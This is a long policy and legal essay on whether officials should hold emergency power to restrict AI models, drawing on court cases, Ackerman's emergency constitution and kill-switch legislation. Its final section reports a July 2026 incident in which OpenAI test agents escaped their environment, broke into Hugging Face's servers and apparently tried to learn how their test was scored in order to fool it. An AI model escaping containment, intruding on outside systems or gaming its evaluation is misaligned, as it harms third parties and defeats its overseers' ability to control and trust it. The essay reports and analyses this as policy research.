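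The executive did not keep its legal basis secret in any of these three deference cases. The Navy told Egan in writing why it meant to refuse him and invited him to reply. The terrorism statute was public, and Trump's proclamation explained across a dozen pages how officials had chosen the countries. The cases therefore support light review of an official's reasons but offer little support for withholding those reasons altogether.

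The nearest precedent for an AI company is the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in March 2026. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk under two different statutes, and the company challenged each in a different court. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused a stay, and its reasoning followed the third argument, about the unequal harm that errors do. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military supplies during a war.

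The same court upheld the label in September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November.

Defenders of discretion can fairly call this ruling their best AI precedent, but it concerned who supplies the Pentagon. An order that stops a company from serving the public goes much further. Even in the military setting, the majority examined whether the Pentagon had support for its conclusion and found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest it. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank sympathetic to the administration, defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* but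 accepts that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review".

### How officials have made the argument about AI

In June, officials argued mainly from severity and urgency. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as saying the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". A senior White House official said "our hands were tied", according to IAPP. Lutnick relied on his own expertise when he partly lifted the order two weeks later. He had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place", Zimmermann (2026) reports in *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*.

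These statements don't include the argument that publication would help attackers. Sacks discussed the jailbreak in public, so he evidently thought it was safe for people to know that much. In the supply-chain litigation, government lawyers pointed out that one of the statutes lets the Pentagon limit disclosure. But Judge Rita Lin noted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that they had filed the entire record on the public docket.

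Besides the four arguments, officials have also relied on whether they trust the company. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official complained that Anthropic's handling of the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. In May, a government lawyer told the appeals court that the Pentagon faced an "increasingly hostile posture" and a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

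Trust matters when the government buys software that it cannot fully inspect. It is a much less convincing reason to restrict a product sold to everyone else, because a company cannot prove with a test result that it deserves trust. At the same hearing, Katsas emphasised the concern that "the model is unpredictable". Every large AI model is unpredictable to some degree, so if that were enough to justify a restriction, officials could restrict any model whenever they lost confidence in its maker.

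### Hidden mistakes and hidden favours

When officials keep information secret from attackers, they also hide their own mistakes from people who could correct them. The Pentagon's main written justification for one of its two labels was a four-page memo warning that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change its behaviour, during a military operation. Anthropic learned of this reasoning only by suing. It then gave undisputed evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests and approves every replacement. The government stopped defending the claim. Lin concluded in August that Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" the misunderstanding if anyone had asked, and she ruled that label unlawful.

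The government's fallback argument was that Anthropic might build unwanted behaviour into a future version. Lin found that this risk was not urgent because the Pentagon decides when to install new models. A month later, the appeals court reviewing the other label held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" such manipulation, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The memo's main technical claim, however, was wrong, and the error came to light through a lawsuit.

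Favouritism is harder to detect, because a favoured company and a safe one can receive the same treatment. Uren (2026), in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*, argues that formal assessments of new models would be better than relying on phone calls from Amazon's chief executive. Since he expects no such process from this administration, he advises Anthropic to "manage upward" and agree when officials ask it to reassess its safeguards. In September Lutnick said Anthropic was "back on the right side" with the administration, Axios reported. By then the company had built a new filter and promised closer cooperation. Outsiders who never saw the government's evidence cannot tell how much the filter and the improved relations each mattered.

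An essay in The American Conservative accuses Posner and Vermeule of assuming that presidents will not lie or settle scores in an emergency, and cites the internment of Japanese Americans in the Second World War. The Supreme Court deferred to the military then too, in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). In 2011 the Justice Department acknowledged that its lawyers had withheld a naval intelligence report from the Court that undercut the claim of a mass threat. Judges cannot correct for evidence they never see, which is an argument for giving them more access. Posner and Vermeule could answer that review failed when the country needed it most.

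Their broader reply is that politics restrains presidents better than law does. In passages quoted by Law & Liberty, they call the executive "in some ways more constrained than ever before", because of "politics and public opinion". Presidents face elections and need people to believe them the next time they announce an emergency. The Claremont Review of Books' *A review of The Executive Unbound* argues that the book underrates Congress, which the reviewer believes still often checks presidents, even when the same party controls both branches. President Obama's fellow Democrats, for instance, were reluctant to give him more power to cancel spending.

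The June order gives this reply some support. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed the open letter against it. Members of both parties demanded answers, and Lutnick soon lifted the order. But the critics could object because they had learned of the order from Anthropic's announcement, the shutdown and a leak. If Lutnick had quietly told the company to disable one capability, few people would have noticed. Political restraint depends on some publicity, so anyone who relies on it has a reason to support publishing at least an order's legal basis.

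### The facts the view depends on

The case for discretion holds only if officials have information that would change a well-informed outsider's mind. They probably have such information about foreign adversaries, but the developer usually knows more about the model itself, as the Pentagon's memo illustrates. The case for confidentiality also requires that even a short public notice naming the statute and the finding would help attackers more than it would help the people trying to fix the problem.

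The argument from speed assumes that harm would arrive before a court could act, that the order would prevent the harm rather than send attackers to another model, and that a mistaken shutdown would do little lasting damage. Posner and Vermeule's comparison adds the claim that officials make better decisions in emergencies than they would if judges who had seen the same evidence reviewed them. This claim is the hardest to test while orders are confidential, because the public can't see the mistakes that would count against it.

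## The case for acting first and justifying the order afterwards

The argument from speed is strongest in the first hours of an emergency. By the second week, officials have had time to write down what they know, test the model again and consider whether a filter would be enough instead of a shutdown. People who hold the middle view would therefore let an official suspend a model within hours, without a hearing. The order would then lapse on a fixed date unless the government had published the order's legal basis and defended it before an independent body, probably a court.

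Under the middle view, the government has to persuade someone that the restrictions should continue, and if it does nothing, the model becomes available again. In June 2026, by contrast, the restrictions on Fable and Mythos continued until Lutnick chose to lift them, and anyone who wanted them lifted sooner had to persuade him or sue.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

The best-known design for a power of this kind comes from Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, an essay on terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, expected more attacks. He thought that no elected government could refuse a frightened public's demand for action, so politicians would override a flat ban on emergency measures. He worried more about measures that outlast the panic, and set out to make them easy to start but hard to keep in force.

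Under Ackerman's proposal, the executive could act alone for one week if the legislature was sitting, and for at most two if it was not. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require 60% of the vote, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%, so 21 opponents in a chamber of 100 could eventually end it. Ackerman doubts that any government could hold 80% for long unless the attacks continued. He also expects a president who knows those votes are coming to use the powers more sparingly from the start.

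To stop governments from letting an emergency lapse and declaring a new one the next day, the essay proposes in a footnote that the majority needed for a new declaration would fall only gradually, on the same schedule as it rose. If the last extension needed 80%, a new emergency two months later would still need 70%.

Congress is unlikely to vote every few weeks on one company's product, so a court would probably have to take the legislature's place for an AI order. A rising standard of proof could replace the rising majorities. Officials might need only reasonable grounds for the first week, then evidence that the danger is more likely than not real, and after a month or two, clear and convincing evidence. To reissue a lapsed order on the same facts, they would have to meet the standard they had just failed to meet. Otherwise, an official could keep a seven-day order in force indefinitely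 by reissuing it every week.

Ackerman saw that his scheme would give the executive a new reason to hide mistakes, because the executive would need its opponents' votes. He would therefore give opposition members most of the seats on the oversight committees, with immediate access to every document. The committees, rather than the executive, would decide how much to publish. He rejected complete openness because terrorists could read whatever was published, but he pointed out that much secret information loses its value within a week or so. After the emergency, an opposition-led inquiry would publish a report within a year.

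The equivalent for an AI order would be a judge who receives the whole file, including the jailbreak, and decides what the public can see and when. An inquiry would also be useful after an order as short as June's, whose controls ended before any court had examined the government's evidence for them.

The comparison with terrorism fails in one important respect. Nobody doubts that a large attack has happened, but when a tester finds a jailbreak that has not yet hurt anyone, the company and the government may disagree about whether there is an emergency at all, as they did in June. It then matters a great deal who has the authority to declare one.

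### Who declares the emergency

*The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) draws on the Roman Republic for the principle that whoever declares an emergency should not gain power from it. When the Senate thought a crisis called for a dictator, one of the consuls, the republic's two chief magistrates, named one. The dictator, who could not make the decision that one was needed, then held extraordinary powers for a particular task and for no more than six months.

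According to *State of Emergency*, an economic study of constitutional emergency rules, about 90% of constitutions have them. The rules specify who may declare an emergency and who receives which powers, but they don't always give these roles to different people. Ackerman criticises the French constitution for letting the president both declare an emergency and prolong it.

Under the June order, Lutnick both judged the danger and used the power. Congress could separate these roles by requiring a technical body to certify that a model gives its users a specified dangerous ability, and letting the department restrict the model only while that certificate remains in force.

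Choosing a body to issue the certificate would be difficult. The government's main office for testing models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department, so its certificate would come from the commerce secretary's own staff. The intelligence agencies are more independent of the secretary but usually know more about adversaries than about models, and a court is independent but cannot test models. Waiting for a certificate would also delay the order. Congress could avoid most of that delay by letting the official act alone for the first few days and requiring the outside certificate only to continue the order.

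### Who wants this for AI, and what they ask for

Anthropic's proposals come closest to making this case in full. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June, two days before Lutnick's letter, Amodei compares advanced models to aircraft. He wants outside testers to assess them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. His example of a good regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground an operator immediately on its own authority and face review afterwards. He also proposes that anyone facing adverse government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's, which would probably help a small customer such as Legion more than Anthropic.

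Anthropic (2026) published a longer policy framework alongside the essay. In one version, a government agency would have to ask a court to restrict a model. If a catastrophe was imminent, a provisional restriction could take effect before a court ruled, but it would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. This is very close to the middle view. But Anthropic offers it as one of several options for legislators to combine, and does not say how long the period should be or whether the agency must publish its reasons.

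Under "cabined discretion", another option in the framework, the agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report, an evaluator who had too little access, or a finding by the company or the evaluator that a released model still poses a significant risk of catastrophe. It could not act on its own assessment of risk. The June order would probably not have been allowed, because the government says it relied on its own evaluation of a jailbreak discovered after the launch. An agency that learned of an imminent attack from an intercepted message would also have to wait for an evaluator or the company to agree. The best argument for executive discretion is that officials sometimes know things nobody else does, and this option would stop them from acting on that knowledge alone. A provisional order with a court deadline would let them act on it and still protect the company.

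Anthropic has been the target of two government actions and would gain from rules that make a third harder. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. The framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Exempting small rivals weakens the accusation, but a growing competitor would face the new costs just as it began to catch up.

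Rozenshtein also wants a statute but says much less about what it should contain. He calls Lutnick's letter "standardless" but leaves open whether advanced models should need licences. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends public criteria for restricting a released model, including a threshold that separates a bug the company can patch from a national-security emergency. It also recommends a process for appealing or narrowing an order, and a notice period before an order takes effect. A notice period longer than a few hours would stop the government from acting first in the cases where speed matters most.

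In *Radical Optionality*, an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should prepare to regulate powerful AI, but they do not straightforwardly support the middle view. They deliberately avoid proposing any expansion of emergency powers, which they call "a double-edged sword". They accept that the worst AI scenarios would require fast and decisive executive action. But they wrote in April, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and thought the government appeared to be abusing wartime powers to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation. The difficulty, they think, is that a president might need to do exactly the same things in a real emergency.

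The essay's main answer is to collect information early, because a better-informed government can respond to an emergency less heavy-handedly. To prevent regulators from abusing their powers, it relies on oversight by Congress and the White House. White House oversight would be a weak check on an order that the White House itself wanted. Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) discussed the essay on a podcast, *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, three days before the June order. Rozenshtein is a visiting senior fellow at the institute, so his views are not entirely independent of the essay's.

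None of these proposals sets the number of days an order could last before review. Any statute, including the AI Kill Switch Act, has to set one, and of the two main objections to the middle view, one is a reason for a shorter limit and the other for a longer one.

### Whether review comes too late

A company that successfully challenges an order in court can still lose customers. Anthropic described Fable as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and all of them lost access in one evening. A firm that has built its product on the model may move to a competitor within days and stay there, even if a judge rules on the tenth day that the order was unlawful.

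Supporters of the middle view can reply that automatic review would still be earlier than what happened in June. A hearing on the seventh day would have taken place on 19 June, four days before Legion filed its lawsuit. Because the statute would require the hearing, a company could also get one without suing and starting a dispute with the officials who will handle its next release.

Compensation could cover some of the remaining loss. Ackerman's design includes payments to people harmed by emergency measures. If an AI order failed at review, the government could pay for the company's refunds and its customers' cost of switching to another model. Officials would then have a financial reason to try a filter before a shutdown. But lost business is hard to measure, and the bill for a popular model might be large enough to make officials hesitate in a real emergency.

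Courts can sometimes prevent the harm altogether. EFF, which supported Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, says that a preliminary injunction stopped the sanctions before they took effect and that they would otherwise have cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars. But this example is weak support for the middle view, because the court had time to act before the sanctions took effect, whereas Anthropic had both models offline within five hours of receiving Lutnick's letter.

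Acting first will therefore harm some innocent users. Legislators could reduce that harm by requiring the government to justify broader measures sooner. It might have to defend a complete shutdown within 48 or 72 hours, but have two weeks to defend a block on a few suspicious accounts.

### Whether officials would wait too long

Shorter deadlines strengthen the opposite objection, that having to justify an order can delay it. Officials who know they must soon defend an order may want the whole file ready before they sign it. They might commission another test and consult more lawyers while attackers are already using the model.

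The middle view is meant to avoid this by requiring very little on the first day. Under Ackerman's proposal, the executive needs no approval during the first week. An official suspending a model could start with a page naming the statute and the finding, then assemble the evidence while the order was in force. Regulators in several other fields already work roughly this way.

Officials say they had already checked Amazon's findings with the NSA before they sent the June letter. If so, much of what a judge would have asked for already existed, and a duty to defend the order a week later need not have slowed anyone down. A hearing would also have been a good way to test the officials' account.

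Officials might also avoid formal orders. They could telephone a chief executive, ask for a model's withdrawal and mention what might follow a refusal. If the company agreed, there would be no order to publish and no deadline. Officials tried persuasion first in June, and strict rules for formal orders would make it more attractive. A statute could apply its deadlines from the moment an official demands a withdrawal under threat, and let the company report the demand to the court in confidence. Companies that want to stay on good terms with the government might still not report it, and their customers would rarely know about the call. An oversight committee of the kind Ackerman describes, with access to every document, would have a better chance of finding such calls than a court that has to wait for a complaint.

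## The case against any special emergency power over AI models

The middle view relies on judges and legislators to hold officials to the conditions of an emergency power, but opponents of any such power expect them to fail. They predict that officials will learn which words satisfy a court, that judges will rarely overrule a security agency on a few days' notice, and that a power written for catastrophes will soon be used for lesser problems. Published reasons, time limits and court review, they argue, would then mostly make a dangerous power look respectable.

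Hardly anyone has made this whole argument about AI. Its parts come from an older literature on emergencies and from critics of the June 2026 order, the executive order that preceded it, and the AI Kill Switch Act.

### Singling out one company

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, judged the June order by rule-of-law principles. People should be able to find out what the rules are, but Anthropic, rather than the government, announced the order. People should also be able to adjust their conduct in advance, but almost nobody had expected officials to use export law in this way. Finally, officials should act only where they have clear authority. On this point, the commentary quotes two lawyers, Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, who argue that export rules were designed for "discrete transfers of static information between known parties", whereas a model produces unlimited replies for users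 who may be anonymous.

A statute of the kind the middle view proposes could meet those three complaints, but not necessarily a fourth, that governments should treat like cases alike. According to the commentary, if hacking ability justified restricting Fable, the administration should have been writing to other laboratories too. Under such a statute, an official could publish an order against one company, let it expire on time and defend it in court while competitors kept selling equally capable models. A judge could object to the unequal treatment only if the statute allowed a comparison between companies.

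The Cato Institute commentary, however, argues that Congress should pass a framework for AI, and it approvingly quotes Anthropic's call for a statutory process. It doesn't conclude that the government should have no emergency power over AI models. Its criticism is a strong argument against the June order but a much weaker one against a better-designed order.

### Governing by control of access

The legal scholar J. Benton Heath is more sceptical of the whole method. He examined the executive order of 2 June in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, written for Just Security before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Heath argues that the administration prefers to govern by controlling access to goods, money and information, which lets it reward allies and punish enemies without making rules in the ordinary way or answering to courts.

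Under the executive order, the NSA uses a classified process to decide whether a new model is a "covered frontier model". The developer is then expected to give the government access for 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order does not define these partners or specify when anyone else may use the model. Heath reads this as allowing officials and a few companies to keep a model from everyone else indefinitely.

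The scheme is voluntary, but Heath thinks the largest developers have good reasons to join, because they would help write the rules and official approval would protect them from smaller competitors. Making the scheme compulsory would only entrench this arrangement. Heath acknowledges that the use of the order he describes is ambitious and might come to nothing.

Later events fit his account fairly well. Lutnick first restored Mythos for a list of approved organisations, and Kessler told Congress that BIS had tools to use against companies that ignored the voluntary process. This is a problem for the middle view, because its safeguards mainly help a company willing to fight an order. A company that expects to do well from private negotiations may never use them, and its smaller competitors have no order to challenge.

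### Procedures that do not constrain

In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), the legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus sets out the fullest theory behind the claim that safeguards can disguise a power without limiting it. He calls a situation in which no law limits the executive a legal black hole. In a grey hole, legal limits exist but are so weak that the government can do more or less as it pleases. Dyzenhaus thinks grey holes do more harm, and writes that a little legality can be "more lethal to the rule of law than none". A government in a grey hole can point to a statute and a hearing to claim that the law is on its side, which a government in a black hole cannot do.

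One of Dyzenhaus's examples had safeguards much like those proposed for AI orders. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UK allowed indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects whom it could not deport because they might be tortured. Suspects could contest the finding against them before a specialist tribunal, which also had to review each detention periodically. The power to detain lapsed on a set date unless renewed. Dyzenhaus still considers this a legal black hole, because the government regarded the threat as permanent and the detainees faced imprisonment without charge for the foreseeable future.

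Officials could keep renewing an emergency order on an AI model until the model is obsolete if they only have to show that the danger continues. A model that can find security flaws when the order is issued will still be able to find them when the order comes up for renewal. Renewal would test whether the order is still needed only if officials had to show something more, such as that a filter still could not deal with the problem.

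In 2004, however, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled that the British scheme unlawfully discriminated against foreigners. Most of the judges accepted the government's claim that there was an emergency. Their ruling left the statute in force, but Parliament replaced it the following year. Court review eventually worked, but such a slow process would not be much use to a company with a product to sell.

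Dyzenhaus also finds a contradiction in Ackerman's emergency constitution. Ackerman gives judges a small role because they have usually given way to the executive in emergencies, yet he relies on them to stop a president who ignores the emergency constitution. A version for AI that replaces the legislature's votes with court hearings would depend on judges even more. Their recent record is mixed. One federal judge found the Pentagon's case against Anthropic badly mistaken, but a month later an appeals court upheld a second label based on similar fears.

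*Legal Holes* (2009) notes that Vermeule, who defends broad executive discretion, borrowed the terms "black hole" and "grey hole" from Dyzenhaus for an article on US administrative law. Both can agree that courts often review emergency measures weakly and still draw opposite lessons. Dyzenhaus insists that law can govern emergencies. He wants judges to require real justification from the government where grey holes now exist, and he welcomes experiments with new institutions, including specialist tribunals. His theory is therefore better as a test for an emergency statute than as an argument against having one. To pass, a statute would have to let a company learn enough of the government's case to answer it, and let the judge rule against the government.

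### Whether emergency powers create emergencies

Even if courts do their job, officials who hold an emergency power may start to see emergencies more often. Justice Robert Jackson raised this concern in a 1952 Supreme Court case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*. In April of that year, during the Korean War, President Truman told Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Court ruled the seizure unlawful less than two months later. In a separate opinion agreeing with the result, Jackson wrote that he suspected the framers of the Constitution had left out a general emergency power partly because such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

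His main evidence was Germany's Weimar Republic, whose president could suspend individual rights when public order was seriously endangered. Governments of every kind used this power, more than 250 times in 13 years, before Hitler persuaded President Hindenburg to suspend the rights for good. That count alone does not prove that the power tempted governments to use it unnecessarily, because Germany also went through attempted coups and economic collapse in those years. Internet shutdowns are a closer comparison for AI, because in both cases officials can cut off a service that millions of people use.

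Jackson concluded that emergency powers are compatible with free government only if someone other than the executive who uses them controls them. He noted that in France only parliament could declare a "state of siege", and parliament could end it. British ministers had governed through two world wars with vast powers under Parliament's supervision. Opponents of any special power can use Jackson's warning, but his conclusion is closer to the middle view.

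### A shutdown switch as a target

Another objection is that attackers might get control of a mandatory kill switch. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the secretary of homeland security order developers to use it, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). A commentary in CyberScoop, *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, warns that banks, power grids and water systems are coming to depend on AI agents, so a built-in way to turn the agents off would also be a way to disrupt all three. Foreign governments might also refuse to rely on American systems that Washington could shut down.

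The Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the NSA developed in 1993, had a built-in means for the government to read messages. A year later, the cryptographer Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it. The chip is an imperfect precedent for a shutdown switch because, as CyberScoop acknowledges, it put the secrecy of messages at risk, whereas a switch threatens the availability of a service. The precedent is weaker still because the flaw mainly let users evade the government's access and did not let strangers read their messages.

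For hosted models, a legal duty to keep the ability to cut off access probably adds little risk. Providers already have that ability, as Anthropic showed when it cut off access within five hours in June, and attackers who took over a provider's systems could already use it. The danger would be much greater if the law led to a remote control that officials could operate themselves, or to a switch inside copies running on customers' own computers. Foreign trust would be lost however the shutdown was engineered, because that loss depends on the legal power to order one.

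The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) dismisses the scenarios behind the "AI kill switch" bill as science fiction. But according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), Lieu and his co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the bill after OpenAI admitted that its models had gone out of control and hacked into a major repository of computer code.

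### Ordinary law and open court

Opponents of a special power would rely first on ordinary legislation, applied to every developer and in place before anything goes wrong. CyberScoop suggests compulsory red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, stronger security requirements, and clear liability rules. People can already sue for some of the harm a product causes, and the threat of damages gives companies a reason to be careful. That reason is weaker when the possible harm is far more than the company could pay for.

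To stop a model before it does harm, the government or a private group would ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. On 12 November 2026, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They asked for an injunction to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

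The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly;
- building AI that is broadly as intelligent as people, or more so;
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
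- releasing models that break into other people's computers;
- releasing models that could slip out of their developers' control.

The plaintiffs also call this conduct a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health or to people's use of their property. They say it has harmed the nonprofits by forcing them to divert resources from other work. Much of their evidence comes from the companies' leaders, including Amodei's estimate of a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Such statements show that the companies take the risk seriously, but a judge will probably also want to know which conduct would cause the harm.

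By 13 November no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response, and no ruling appears to have followed since. The suit is an example of seeking a restriction through the courts, though the nonprofits have not said that the government should lack emergency powers. The companies can read the accusations and answer them in public, and the nonprofits must prove their case. But the nonprofits want a far broader order than the June one, so a public process does not guarantee a narrow restriction.

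The other drawback is that lawsuits can be slow. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June under consumer-protection, negligence, product-liability and nuisance law. In September the state asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the request was still pending in mid-November. After Florida made the request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, though it may have had reasons other than the request. Lawsuits can also single out one company, and OpenAI's spokesperson called for policies that cover the whole industry, "not just one company".

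Different courts may also place conflicting demands on companies. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, seeking among other things to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values. Bot Mutiny mentions another lawsuit, which accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

Courts can move much faster when they have to. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side first, and an order issued that way normally lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it. In June, officials could have taken the NSA's assessment to a judge on Friday evening. But they would have needed to show that Anthropic was probably breaking a law, and no federal statute clearly prohibits releasing a model with safeguards that users can bypass. If Congress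 prohibited such releases, the opponents' procedure would look much like Anthropic's proposal for an agency that goes to court. The two sides would then disagree mainly about whether an official could act alone for the first few hours.

### If officials borrow another power

Without a special emergency power, officials can still act in an emergency, but they will turn to unsuitable laws, as Lutnick did when he used export controls on a chatbot. Lieu argues that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. Jackson wrote in 1952 that when Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, there is a "zone of twilight" in which its inaction may invite the president to act alone.

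Opponents can reply that Congress had given Truman three procedures that might have applied to the steel mills, and he used none of them. Officials might likewise leave a new AI power with strict conditions unused and keep sending export letters. The new power would also make some bad orders harder to defeat. Jackson wrote that a president acting with Congress's authorisation gets "the strongest of presumptions", whereas an official who stretches an old statute is easier to challenge. Similarly, Heath predicted that courts would quickly block a compulsory AI permit system that had no plausible basis in statute.

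That prediction offers less protection than it seems to, because ECRA gave Lutnick at least an arguable statutory basis and the June order ended before any court tested it.

The law professor Oren Gross proposes a more radical answer, which Dyzenhaus describes and rejects. In a true emergency, officials would break the law, admit it openly and ask the public, the courts or the legislature to approve what they had done. The law would then contain no emergency power for later officials to abuse, and the risk of punishment would make officials hesitate before breaking it. Dyzenhaus expects officials to learn that they will always be forgiven. A company in Anthropic's position would also have to decide within hours whether to obey an order that the government admitted was unlawful.

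Opponents of a special power therefore have to do more than defeat the AI Kill Switch Act. Jackson thought Truman's position was so weak because Congress had already passed laws on seizures and Truman had ignored them. To put a commerce secretary in the same position, Congress would have to state that export and sanctions law does not cover the use of a hosted model, or at least restore full court review when officials apply that law to such use.

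## How fast AI incidents move, and what an order can stop

Defenders of broad executive discretion argue that an AI threat can do its damage before a court has time to act. The best-documented test of that argument came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls it the first publicly verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved company's systems on their own from start to finish.

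### The July 2026 incident, hour by hour

OpenAI was testing how well two models could find and exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it offers to the public. The other, an internal-only research model, did most of what followed. Both ran as agents, which carry out long tasks with little human help, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability.

Most of the times below come from OpenAI's August technical report. The time of the last action comes from Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The entry for 16 July comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and the last entry comes from Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

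| Date and time (UTC) | Time since start | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | 0 | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11 July, 04:38 | 77 hours | Agents obtain confidential data from Hugging Face's servers |
| 11 July, 16:07 | 88 hours | Agents run their first command on those servers |
| 13 July, 14:14 | 134 hours | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts network access |
| 16 July | 8 days | Hugging Face announces the intrusion and says it has told law enforcement |
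| 19 July, 12:03 | 276 hours | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | 282 hours | OpenAI starts stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | 12 days | OpenAI finds the link and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | 13 days | OpenAI announces its models' role |
| 23 July | 15 days | A White House official says the president's technology adviser has been briefed |

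The agents gained administrator-level control over several groups of Hugging Face servers less than 13 hours after first running code on one server. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* calculates that 44% of the roughly 17,600 separate actions Hugging Face recovered took place on 11 July. Bloomberg's sources said a human hacker would have needed weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

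People were much slower to notice. Hugging Face's security tools produced warnings during the attack, but nobody connected them in time, and the company caught the intrusion only at the end of the weekend. OpenAI's alert came almost six days after the last action at Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion by itself before the two companies spoke.

The harm was small for a breach this deep. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets connected to the tests they were taking, though they also downloaded four private code repositories. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that reviewed the agents' records, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scoring system (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Someone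 who wanted to damage Hugging Face could have done far more harm with the same access.

### When an order could have helped

An order would have been most useful before 8 July. In May an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about the same series of tests, and on-call staff decided the tests could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some could have led to an earlier response. A government order to halt the tests would probably have prevented the intrusion, but there is no sign that any official knew of the problem. Covino and his co-authors point out that no federal rule requires companies to report incidents involving internal models, and that this one probably fell below the reporting thresholds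 in state law.

During the attack, officials would not have known which company to send an order to. Hugging Face still could not identify the model behind the intrusion when it announced the attack on 16 July. It had called the FBI before OpenAI contacted it about the hack, according to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), but the FBI could not have ordered a shutdown without knowing whose model was responsible.

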